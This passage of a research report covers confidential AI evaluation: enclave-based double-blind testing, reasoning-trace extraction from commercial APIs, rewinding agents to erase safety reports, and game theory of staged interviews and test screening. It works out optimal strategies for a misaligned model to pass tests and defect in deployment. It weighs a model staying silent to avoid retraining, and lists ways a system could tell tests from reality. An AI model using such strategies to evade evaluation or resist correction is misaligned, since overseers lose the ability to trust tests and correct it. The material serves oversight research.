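In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that outsiders could exploit this reuse to recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, including private data in logs that developers had made public. Raymond (2026) writes in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ* that the researchers told the companies first, and that countermeasures had since stopped the published attacks.

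Alexander Panfilov, who led the research, said that some reasoning could still be extracted and that a complete repair would require redesigning the services, according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*. An Anthropic spokesman said that the company was working on short-term measures and that nobody had obtained its encryption keys or entered its systems. Google and OpenAI didn't comment. In October, Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks, says Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that competitors were now extracting 10 to 100 times less of Claude's reasoning, though this claim concerned large-scale copying in general.

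### One session, one recipient, one moment

According to El Español's *Un grupo de expertos descifra los últimos modelos de razonamiento* (2026), the researchers recommended tying each block to its context. The usual kind of encryption makes part of this easy by letting the sender attach a label. Decryption fails unless the receiver supplies exactly the same label. For example, if the label is "session 814, Alice's account, step 6" and the server fills it in from the current request, a block from Alice's session won't open in Bob's.

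The label doesn't prevent a rewind within the session. Alice can go back to step 6, return the same block and ask a different question, and the label will still match. The server can refuse only if it has a record that session 814 has continued past step 6, and a service that stores nothing between requests has no such record. This is useful for most customers, because it lets them edit an earlier message and try again, but it would be a serious gap for a model that should answer an inspector only once.

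The inspector needs the same three ties on replies from a sealed machine. Otherwise the operator could answer Thursday's question with an encrypted reply he recorded on Monday, just as he could resend her old signed order to a restored machine. If she sends a new random number with each question and the machine must include it in the encrypted reply, she will notice if the operator substitutes an old reply. She can rely on the number being new because the operator can't rewind her computer.

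The company that runs a commercial model can still read the model's reasoning, because it has the encryption key. An inspector who uses the ordinary service may have blocks of the model's reasoning about her questions on her computer. She should guard them as carefully as the transcript.

### Reports that have already arrived

An overseer can also use evidence that a rewind doesn't erase. Suppose a company's agent sends an inspector a signed report whenever a safety test fails. At two o'clock it reports a brake failure. The company then restores the agent to its one o'clock state and deletes the failed test from the agent's files. If the inspector later questions the agent, it will truthfully answer that it has no record of a failure, but she still has the signed report.

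She can also arrange the reports so that they expose the rewind. Suppose the agent numbers its reports in order, keeps the count in its saved state, and signs each report with a key that the company can't use without the agent. The brake report was number 12. After the restore, the agent's next report, about a faulty door, is also number 12. Two different reports with the same number show that someone restored or copied the agent. In Bob's case, random reference numbers hid this repetition. Restoring the agent after an innocent crash would leave the same evidence, so the inspector would still have to ask the company what happened.

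This works only for reports that reach her. The company controls the agent's network connection, so it can block the brake report and restore the agent from the checkpoint. If she expected a report every day, she would notice a missing one, but the company could let the agent send a harmless report instead. To prevent that, someone outside the company would have to record each test result before the agent received it, as the keeper in the key-share design does with each input.

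Anything the company learns by questioning the agent also survives a rewind, even though the agent keeps no trace of the question.

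## Evaluations and negotiations run inside secure hardware

A few organisations have already questioned a company's AI model in a way meant to hide the questions from the company. On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. A double-blind evaluation hides the model's weights from the outside evaluators and their questions from the developer.

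The main aim was to keep test questions out of future training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Such leaks can be accidental, so even an honest company may break a promise not to train on an evaluator's questions.

### Who supplied what

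The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons had kept these questions in reserve, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a research institute that specialises in evaluating AI, handled the questions and graded the answers.

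| Party | What it supplied | What the design let it see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and the code that runs the model | Neither the questions nor the answers |
| MLCommons | The questions | Its own questions |
| AVERI | Encryption of the questions, grading of the answers | The questions and answers, but not the weights |
| Google Cloud | A machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both with enclave protection | Encrypted data |

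The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own unreleased questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure as follows:

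1. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the machine off.
2. Each side sends the enclave a new random number. The enclave returns a signed report that contains this number, fingerprints of its software and a public key that it created when it started. Each side compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.
3. Each side uploads its files and code.
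4. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed.

The fourth step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. PySyft therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would include a function that adds numbers, for example, but not one that sends data over the network. The other side then knows that the hidden code can't send that side's files anywhere, even without knowing what the code calculates.

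### What the evaluators took on trust

The trial didn't fully meet this standard. Google's code used many in-house components, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. Some of the code therefore ran without anyone outside Google inspecting it or limiting it to the agreed functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

AVERI also relied on Google to confirm that the enclave was genuine, because Google's services signed and checked the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same fingerprint, because the build uses Google's private signing keys.

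Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In this trial, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model. An evaluator who suspected Google would therefore have been relying for protection on Intel and NVIDIA hardware that Google housed, and Intel doesn't promise protection against physical attacks.

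Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose stronger hardware for parties that trust each other even less, such as rival states. They would put each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that checks and encrypts everything going in or out. The device would erase its keys if someone tried to open the case. Petrie and colleagues say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

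For an honest developer worried about accidental leaks, the trial improved on a promise not to keep logs. It showed that two organisations could test a commercial model on an unpublished benchmark without either handing its files to the other. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so their paper doesn't show how safe the model was. They say the enclave adds less than 5% to computing time, but the figure comes from NVIDIA's engineers. The greater burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

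The model also ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, so the next step is to extend the method to clusters.

### An earlier trial with GPT-2

OpenMined had tried the same idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe it as a rehearsal. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the institute supplied questions from a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues report that the sample had five rows. Once everything was in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours.

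The enclave hid the model's weights from the institute and the institute's questions from Anthropic, but neither side had complete privacy. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model. Bucknall and colleagues add that the institute could see the model's architecture, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

Beers and Toner point out that in all of OpenMined's projects up to then, the model's owner could refuse any request. They suggest laws that would require companies to accept important research they would rather decline. An inspector would need such a law, because otherwise a company could approve only the questions it didn't mind.

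### The case for evaluator privacy

Most earlier proposals for outside testing focused on protecting the developer. One from OpenMined in 2023 required the model's owner to read and approve all the evaluator's code. Other researchers proposed audits that would use zero-knowledge proofs to keep the weights secret, but assumed that the owner could see the whole audit.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that an AI developer and an evaluator often each need something the other wants to hide, which they call a mutual privacy problem. The evaluator may want to examine the training data, which the developer keeps secret for commercial and legal reasons, while the developer's checks on the evaluator could reveal the evaluator's test questions. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that test a model's knowledge of cyberattacks.

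Evaluators have little power to insist on privacy while testing is voluntary, because the company can walk away. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. But NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluators had no uniform rules and faced an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

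One argument for letting the developer watch is that it knows the model best and may be able to improve the test. After the group now called METR audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more information and access. The evaluators might spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but they would remain more independent.

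Others may object that secret tests are hard for the public to judge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an outside body could accredit evaluators and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open.

A trusted organisation could also replace the enclave. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme in which some participants submit test data and others submit models. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and promises that nobody will train a model on the data. This arrangement doesn't rely on hardware seals, but both sides have to trust NIST.

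### What Google could still work out

Like any developer, Google kept its own copy of the model. In the formula from the inspector's interview, Google had W and s, while the enclave hid the questions x. Trask and colleagues don't discuss what a developer could learn from its copy, from timing or from repeated runs, so the reasoning here is this report's own.

Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions and Google learns only the total number of safe answers. There are 1,001 possible totals, so the score contains at most about 10 bits of information, far too little to reveal the questions. Google would learn more from separate scores for each subject. If the model did badly on cyberattacks, Google could write its own questions on the subject and train the model on them. This might make the model safer, or only better at the kind of question evaluators ask.

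The running time could reveal the score even if Google didn't receive it. Assume that the model answers the 1,000 questions one after another at 100 tokens a second, and that a refusal takes 50 tokens and a harmful answer 500. If it refuses every question, the run takes 500 seconds. Each harmful answer adds 4.5 seconds. From a run of 950 seconds, the company that houses the machine could therefore infer about

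(950 − 500)/4.5 = 100

harmful answers. Real answers vary in length, so the estimate would be rougher. The enclave could prevent this by padding every answer to the same length and always taking the same time.

Repeating the test would be harder. An enclave creates a new key pair whenever it starts, so a restarted enclave couldn't decrypt questions that AVERI had encrypted for the first one. Each enclave also destroys its memory key when it stops. Trask and colleagues don't say whether one approval allows several runs before the enclave stops. Extra runs would mainly benefit AVERI, which received the answers.

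Google could still put its own questions to its copy of the model. This does little harm to a benchmark with hundreds of unpublished questions, since Google is unlikely to think of the same ones. It does much more harm to an inspector who wants to ask about failed tests, because Google could guess that question and use hypothetical questioning to find out how the model tends to answer.

The enclave also can't show that the evaluators tested the right model. Attestation identifies the software, but it doesn't show whether Google gives its customers the same weights. A developer could also train a model to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, wherever the tests take place. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Their hardware might show that no such training took place, but showing this without exposing the developer's methods would also be very difficult.

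### Showing an invention without giving it away

Some people have proposed having AI agents negotiate inside enclaves, where they would learn a secret and then forget it. Inventors have trouble selling ideas because a buyer wants to see an idea before paying, but once he has seen it, he may not need to pay. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson described this problem around 1960.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After he revealed his clock, officials kept changing the conditions for the prize, and he waited decades for the full reward. Non-disclosure agreements and patents offer some protection, but the inventor has to discover the theft, prove it and go to court.

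Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's backing, but the inventor could earn only 40 from it on her own. If she shows it to the investor, he can use it without paying her. She foresees this, so she doesn't show it to him and earns 40, and the other 60 is lost.

In Stephenson and colleagues' solution, the investor and the inventor each send an AI agent into an enclave. The investor gives his agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives hers the idea. Her agent shows the idea to his, and they bargain. If both accept a price, the enclave releases the idea and the payment at the same time. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the whole session.

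The agents split the gain from trade equally. The inventor gets the 40 she could have earned anyway plus half of the remaining 60, so the price is 70 and the investor gains 30. In general, if α is the fraction of the value that she could earn alone, her share is

θ = (1 + α)/2

which is 0.7 when α is 0.4.

Stephenson and colleagues note that someone might break into an enclave if the secret were valuable enough. They suggest splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that a thief would need a certain number of providers to cooperate. If the secret is worth less than some limit, the risk of punishment outweighs the reward for colluding. If that limit is 60, the inventor reveals only the part of the idea worth 60, which is still better than revealing nothing.

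The investor may keep a copy of his agent outside the enclave, but this copy has never seen the invention, so questioning it 1,000 times wouldn't reveal how Harrison's clock works. The investor would be looking for a new fact in the agent's input, whereas the inspected company wants to know how the model behaves.

Rewinding could still help the investor. If agents sometimes make poor bargains, he could rerun the same negotiation 20 times and complete only the run with the lowest price. Stephenson and colleagues recommend setting a lowest acceptable price for the inventor's agent to protect against ordinary mistakes, and this would also limit the damage from rewinding. An outside record that allows only one negotiation would limit it too.

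### When forgetting pays

Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Schlegel and Sun (2025) drop this assumption in *Conditional Recall*. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and they let the other players see who takes it.

In one example, the mafia kills business owners who offer it too little money, to frighten others into paying more. If all the owners publicly take a pill that makes them forget the past, the mafia can no longer build a frightening reputation, so it accepts low offers. An owner who takes the pill alone gains nothing, because the mafia still wants to frighten the others.

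Schlegel and Sun credit the computer engineer Wei Dai with an example in which a shopkeeper can also gain by forgetting. The same customer comes on two days and wants one item each day. The most he will pay is the same on both days, and the shopkeeper knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1.

If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, she charges 0.3. A customer who buys reveals that he values the item highly, so she charges him 0.6 the next day. Otherwise she charges 0.3 again. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him. Her average income is

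0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

If she forgets him overnight, she charges 0.5 on both days. He has no reason to hold back, so he buys on both days if the item is worth at least 0.5 to him. She earns 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 on average, more than if she had remembered.

Schlegel and Sun note that a computer agent could keep hidden copies. The example shows why the customer should worry, although the following calculation isn't theirs. Suppose the shopkeeper is a program that deletes its memory in front of the customer but keeps a backup. He believes it has forgotten, so he buys on the first day if the item is worth at least 0.5 to him. If he doesn't buy, the program knows the item is worth less than that to him, and offers it for 0.25 on the second day. Half of these customers accept. This adds

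0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

to its average income, for a total of about 0.56. Pretending to forget is therefore more profitable than forgetting, but only while customers believe the pretence. Once they expect it to remember, its income falls back to 0.45.

A customer who watches the program delete a file still can't tell whether a backup exists. Schlegel and Sun therefore turn to one-time programs and to enclaves that outsiders can check. Both work only if the information has never been outside the enclave in readable form, since neither can erase a copy that someone already has.

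### An account its makers could not open

In 2024, engineers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport/Flashbots built an agent called TEE_HEE that had its own account on the social network X. They wanted to show that its posts didn't secretly come from them. Promising to forget the password would have proved nothing, so they arranged for the enclave to choose a password they had never seen:

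1. They gave the enclave the password to an email account. The enclave checked that the account had no recovery options, and then changed the password to one it had generated.
2. It did the same with the X account and linked it to the new email account. It also removed phone numbers and connected apps, and logged out every other device.
3. It then produced an attestation that included the account's name. The published program could produce this only after it had taken over the account.

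The agent also had a cryptocurrency wallet, whose key it had generated inside the enclave. It posted every 30 minutes.

The secret was a fresh random password, so copies of the agent would not have helped anyone guess it. The agent's makers could run the same code on another computer and see what sort of posts it wrote, but they couldn't publish them from TEE_HEE's account. This protection lasted seven days, after which the enclave released the account's credentials to the makers so that they could recover the account or pass it to another agent.

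If the hardware and published code were sound, nobody outside the enclave had the password during those seven days. The experiment did not show that the agent was free of human control. The language model that wrote the posts ran outside the enclave, through the commercial service OpenRouter, and Nous Research acknowledged trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Whoever handled those requests could in principle have read the agent's prompts or changed its replies. The agent's makers had also written its program and could switch off its only machine at any time.

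Securing the account therefore didn't make the agent's thoughts private. An inspector would need the model itself to run inside the enclave, along with its notes and the software that connects them.

### How models respond to evidence of security

Even inside a secure enclave, an agent may not behave as though its words are private. Bottazzi and Park ran into this problem with language models playing the board game Diplomacy. They expected confidential talks to help the players form alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. The researchers suspected that the models couldn't tell whether their surroundings were secure.

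In March 2026, Bottazzi and Park tested this with ten language models in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. Each model played an inventor's agent that was asked for the full technical details of an invention. They ran every combination of ten inventions and four scenarios five times per model, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

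| What the agent was told | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.750 | 0.894 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passes | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.219 | 0.926 |
| It is in an enclave, but the check fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.437 |

A one-sentence claim in the prompt raised average disclosure by 47%, although the models had no evidence that it was true. A successful check added only 5% to that on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Seven revealed more after the check passed, and three revealed less. When the check failed, all ten revealed less than they had with the claim alone, by amounts from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4.

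Bottazzi and Park measured how much each model relied on the successful check by comparing two changes. C is the change in disclosure when the prompt claims there is an enclave, and A is the further change when the check passes. Their index is

A/(|C| + |A|)

For Grok 3, C was 0.003 and A was 0.105, giving a score of 0.97, so nearly all the change came with the check. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 because the claim alone had already changed its behavior. GPT-4o scored −0.81 because passing the check made it much more secretive.

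The check may not have caused all of this. In the last two scenarios, the models also had a new tool and an instruction to use it before replying. GPT-4o revealed nothing in at least half of its runs after a successful check, and may have been confused by the extra task rather than suspicious. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of what a model believes about its surroundings, and newer models may react differently.

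Bottazzi and Park ran the models without an enclave, and the "attestation" was a few lines of text that the tool returned. They considered repeating the experiment in a real enclave, but saw no way to score replies that nobody outside it could read.

An operator could use the same trick by telling a copy of a model that it was in an enclave, showing it a fake successful check and reading what it revealed. If he controlled the tool's replies, he could also show the real model a failed check to discourage it from talking to an inspector.

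### What a model can check about its surroundings

A language model performs the same calculations on an ordinary server as in an enclave. Bottazzi and Park point out that any evidence about where it is running has to reach it through its context. A copy on an ordinary server with the same state, messages and random numbers therefore produces the same verdict as one in an enclave. If the operator can't obtain the real messages, he can invent equally convincing ones, and the copy has no independent way to check them.

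A more careful model might ask for an attestation that contains a random number it has just chosen, as the evaluators did in Google's trial. This would expose an old attestation, but the operator could pass the number to a real enclave and show the copy the enclave's reply. The signature and the number would both be correct, even though the copy was running on an ordinary server.

The evaluators protect themselves against this by encrypting their questions with the public key in the attestation, so only the enclave can read them. The copy can't protect its answer in the same way, because the operator would have read it in the server's memory before the copy could encrypt it.

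An inspector should check the enclave's attestation on her own computer and not rely on the model's opinion of where it is running. If she encrypts her question for the enclave she has checked, a copy on an ordinary server can't read it. But if she asks the model to speak freely only when it is convinced that it is in an enclave, the operator can find out what it would say by convincing a copy that it is in one.

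## A model tested many times without remembering it

An operator who can copy a model can stage interviews with it. In the safety report example, the company could have an employee pose as the inspector, ask a copy about the failed tests and read the answer. If the model has learned that companies do this, a copy that meets an inspector has reason to doubt that she is real.

Game theory can show what such a model should do if it has consistent preferences about outcomes and acts on them, but a real language model may not meet those conditions.

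### One real interview and twenty staged ones

This example is original and its numbers are invented. The inspector holds one real interview and the company stages n others. The model can't tell them apart, so a copy that would admit to the instruction in one interview would admit to it in all of them. The model values an admission to the inspector at b, perhaps because its developer trained it to care about safety. It values an admission to the company at −c, perhaps because the company will retrain it, and silence at 0.

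If each admission to the company does separate harm, admitting everywhere is worth b − nc, so it pays only when b is greater than nc. If the harm counts only once, admitting everywhere is worth b − c and pays when b is greater than c. With b = 10, c = 1 and n = 20, the two ways of counting give opposite answers:

- Harm for each copy: 10 − 20 × 1 = −10, so the model should stay silent.
- Harm counted once: 10 − 1 = 9, so the model should admit to the instruction.

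Counting once suits the question about failed tests because the company learns the answer from the first admission and nothing from the other 19. Counting each copy would make sense if, for example, the company deleted every copy that talked and the model regarded each deletion as a loss. The company could then make silence the better choice by staging 11 interviews, which would cost very little. The company might not have to stage any interviews if the model believed that it was staging them.

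Even when the harm counts once, a copy can reason its way into silence. Suppose it assumes that the other copies will say nothing. Its own interview has a 1 in 21 chance of being real, so an admission is worth

(1/21) × 10 − (20/21) × 1 ≈ −0.48

Every copy reasons the same way and stays silent, although it would have been worth 9 if they had all admitted. To get the 9, each copy has to recognise that the others will choose as it does.

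Admitting to the instruction only occasionally is worse than silence because, as with randomised answers, the company can interview the model many times and the inspector only once. If each copy has a 1-in-20 chance of admitting to it, the inspector hears the admission 5% of the time, which is worth 0.5 on average. But the chance that at least one of the company's 20 staged interviews produces an admission is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which is an average loss of 0.64. The total is 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14.

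### A signature the company cannot forge

Suppose the model answers sensitive questions only when they carry the inspector's digital signature. The company can't forge that signature, so the copies stay silent in all 20 staged interviews. An admission to the inspector is then worth the full 10. The rehearsals also become useless to the company, because the copies say nothing whether or not they received the instruction.

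The inspector has to sign a new random number from the machine along with her question, because a rewound machine might otherwise accept an old signature.

Even a fresh signature gives no protection if the company has the weights in readable form, because it can run copies with software that approves every signature, as with a fake attestation check. Staged interviews then look genuine, and the model again has to weigh one real interview against 20 false ones. The signature helps only if the model runs on a sealed machine and the company has no usable copy elsewhere. Even then, the machine has to encrypt the reply, because the signature proves only who asked the question.

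### A developer who hides which task is real

An honest developer can use the same uncertainty to test a model she doesn't trust. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a developer deciding whether to use a model for some task. The model is either aligned, meaning it wants what she wants, or misaligned. She can't read its preferences or punish it, but she can test it first.

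A misaligned model that knows when the developer is testing it behaves well until the tests are over, so she learns nothing from them. The developer therefore makes the tests look exactly like the real task and returns the model to the same state before each one. Game theorists call this imperfect recall because the model loses information it once had.

Forgetting makes it hard to carry out a plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a footballer who chooses a side for her penalty kick before the whistle and again just before she kicks. She can score only if the two choices match, but by the second she has forgotten the first. If she picks at random each time, they match only half the time. A misaligned model has a similar problem. Its plan is to behave well in every test and badly in the real task, but it can't tell which one it is in.

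Chen and colleagues use these payoffs, where G and R are positive numbers:

| What happens | Developer and aligned model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| She uses the model and it behaves well | G | −1 |
| She uses the model and it behaves badly | −1 | R |
| She doesn't use the model | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the developer uses the model only if it behaves well in all N tests. An aligned model always does. A misaligned model can choose only one probability of behaving well, γ, which applies to the tests and the real task alike. Its expected payoff is

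γᴺ × [R − (R + 1)γ]

The first part is its chance of passing, and the second is what it expects from the real task. The best choice for the misaligned model is

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

If R is 4, this gives the following results:

| Tests | How often a misaligned model behaves well | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 78% | 0.0005% |

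With more tests, a misaligned model behaves well more often, but it also has more chances to be caught. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first, so each added test lowers the model's chance of passing. They call this the screening effect. A misaligned model that passes also behaves well some of the time in the real task, which they call the disciplining effect.

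Sometimes the developer can do better by using misaligned models too. With R = 4, a misaligned model would accept the real task even if it had to behave well up to 80% of the time. With G = 1, the developer breaks even at 50%. She could run many tests and use any model that behaves well in at least slightly under 80% of them. A misaligned model would aim just above that threshold, and using it would be worth about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her. If half of all models are misaligned, she would average about 0.8, compared with 0.5 from using only the aligned ones. This works when R is greater than 1/G. Otherwise, she can do no better than screening out the misaligned models.

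### If the developer can't bind herself

The 80% rule works only if the developer can commit to it. A model that behaves well 80% of the time is worth using, so without a binding rule she would use it whatever the tests showed. The model would foresee this and always behave badly.

She can still screen, and in the same example two tests are enough for her to average 0.5. She uses the model if it passes both, and one time in five if it fails only the second. A misaligned model then does best by behaving well exactly half the time, so she neither gains nor loses by using it. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment she can't do better than 0.5, the value of using only aligned models.

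The developer could also let the model keep its memory and hide how many tests there will be. Suppose she picks the number of tests at random from 0 to 99. A misaligned model does best by behaving badly at the first opportunity, which is the real task only one time in 100. But the developer has to be willing to use an untested model if she draws 0. Chen and colleagues show that if she isn't bound to do so, the tests are worthless whenever their number has a fixed maximum. In the example her average payoff would be 0, so without a binding promise she needs to erase the model's memory.

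A short series of tests may catch few misaligned models. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a misaligned agent that gets a payoff of 10 for behaving badly in the real task and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs at most two tests. Before each one, there is a 1 in 5 chance that she skips the remaining tests and uses the agent for the real task. The agent does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, which gives it an expected payoff of about 2.43 and gets it to the real task in nearly half of all cases.

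Always behaving badly has a payoff of only 2, but an agent that starts there may never find the better strategy, because behaving well on only one occasion would lower its average payoff by 0.2. The copies that stayed silent because they expected the others to stay silent were stuck in the same way.

Tewolde and colleagues also model tests in several settings, such as a self-driving car in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. An agent might behave perfectly in one setting so that it gets the chance to misbehave in another. Calculating the best strategy is hard in general, but a method called regret matching often found good strategies quickly. One version of it took about seven minutes on a simulation problem with about four million positions.

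### Players who can simulate each other

Copying can also help two parties who don't trust each other. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it cheats, Bob keeps her $100,000. Bob gains more if the robot cheats, so Alice refuses to lend and neither gains anything.

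Now suppose Alice can pay 2,000 dollars to simulate the robot and learn exactly what it will do. An earlier paper, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, covers this case. If Alice always paid for the simulation, Bob would always send an honest robot. But then she could save the 2,000 dollars by trusting him blindly, which would tempt him to cheat. With these numbers, they can reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, where Bob sends a cheating robot 2% of the time and Alice simulates the robot 80% of the time and trusts it blindly otherwise. On average she gains 17,600 dollars and he gains 20,000.

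The 2023 paper showed that simulation helps both sides in any game of this kind, where both would be sure to gain if Bob could commit to a particular action. An AI developer could benefit in the same way by letting a suspicious customer run a copy of its model before signing a contract.

### Randomness the simulator can't predict

If the robot instead makes its choice with fresh random numbers, Alice can learn only how often it cooperates. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, she would learn that it plays each move a third of the time, which wouldn't help her win.

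Bob can exploit this in the loan game. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will still lend to a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, so he has no reason to send a perfectly honest one. He can go down to about 83.3%, where her expected gain from lending is

0.833 × 20,000 − 0.167 × 100,000 ≈ 0

At that point she can't recover the 2,000 dollars, so she has no reason to run the simulation. Without the simulation, Bob would send a robot that always cheats, so she refuses the loan. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't make both sides better off in any game where the robot sees the other player's move before it acts.

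A cautious alternative can help Alice if the robot can't tell which option she has chosen. Suppose she can also make a loan that earns her and Bob 10,000 dollars each if the robot cooperates and costs her only 25,000 if it cheats. If the robot cooperates less than about 88.2% of the time, she prefers this cautious loan, which earns Bob less than the full loan. He therefore has a reason to keep the rate from falling below that threshold, where her expected gain from the full loan is about 5,900 dollars. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sometimes sends a robot that always cheats, and Alice sometimes makes the cautious loan without simulating. She averages about 3,400 dollars and he averages about 17,200.

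An inspector who approves any model above a known pass mark is in Alice's position. Even if she tests 10,000 copies, a company may supply a model that barely passes. If she can also limit what the model may do when its score is merely acceptable, the company has a reason to aim higher.

Unpredictable randomness can also make cooperation possible. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob has to keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice could predict every random choice, she could predict the password and take the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities, a random password keeps his money safe. The example shows that learning less about the other side can leave both better off.

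Simulation doesn't guarantee a good result. When Alice can learn only the probabilities, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, including the one in which she refuses to lend. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that working out whether simulation helps is computationally hard in general.

### Simulations inside simulations

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two AI agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. The agents can watch a simulation of their meeting before they act. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

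Watching one simulation doesn't help. An agent that has just watched one knows that it is in the real meeting, where defecting still pays.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The agents at the deepest level act first, and each level above sees everything that happened below it, but only the choices in the real meeting count.

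Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection below them. An agent that considers defecting has a 1% chance of being in the real meeting, where it would get 5. Otherwise, the agents above see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart gets 1. Defecting is worth

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04

which is much less than the 3 from cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation holds as long as the chance of another simulation is at least one half.

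Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. It therefore has the same weaknesses. One agent could demand that the other accept a bad deal whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also collapses if both agents know the maximum number of simulations.

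As a practical example, Kovarik and colleagues suggest two donors who each fear the other will give too little. Each sends a program to a trusted third party, who runs the nested simulations and donates up to $100,000 for each donor. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they can't tell which run determines the donations.

### When a model can tell a test from reality

A very capable AI system might recognize when it is being tested. It could look for things that a tester can't easily fake, such as a world large enough to explain how its makers came to exist. It could do a calculation that requires enormous computing power and use the result in its later work, where a false answer would cause errors. If it traded on a stock market, millions of people might respond in ways that no simulation could reproduce. A tester could try to alter the system's thoughts so that these checks appeared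 to succeed, but that would give the system a reason to guard against tampering. Anyone who understood a system well enough to deceive it this way might also be able to make it safe without deception.

Kovarik and colleagues reply that a program perceives the world only as a stream of data, which a simulation can in principle reproduce exactly. They think it is more useful to ask which agents and tasks allow a convincing simulation. Simulating the donation programs' environment is easy, but it would be much harder if the programs had access to the donors' online bank accounts, because the tester would need a convincing copy of the bank. Kovarik and colleagues accept that such practical limits are serious and leave them to future work.

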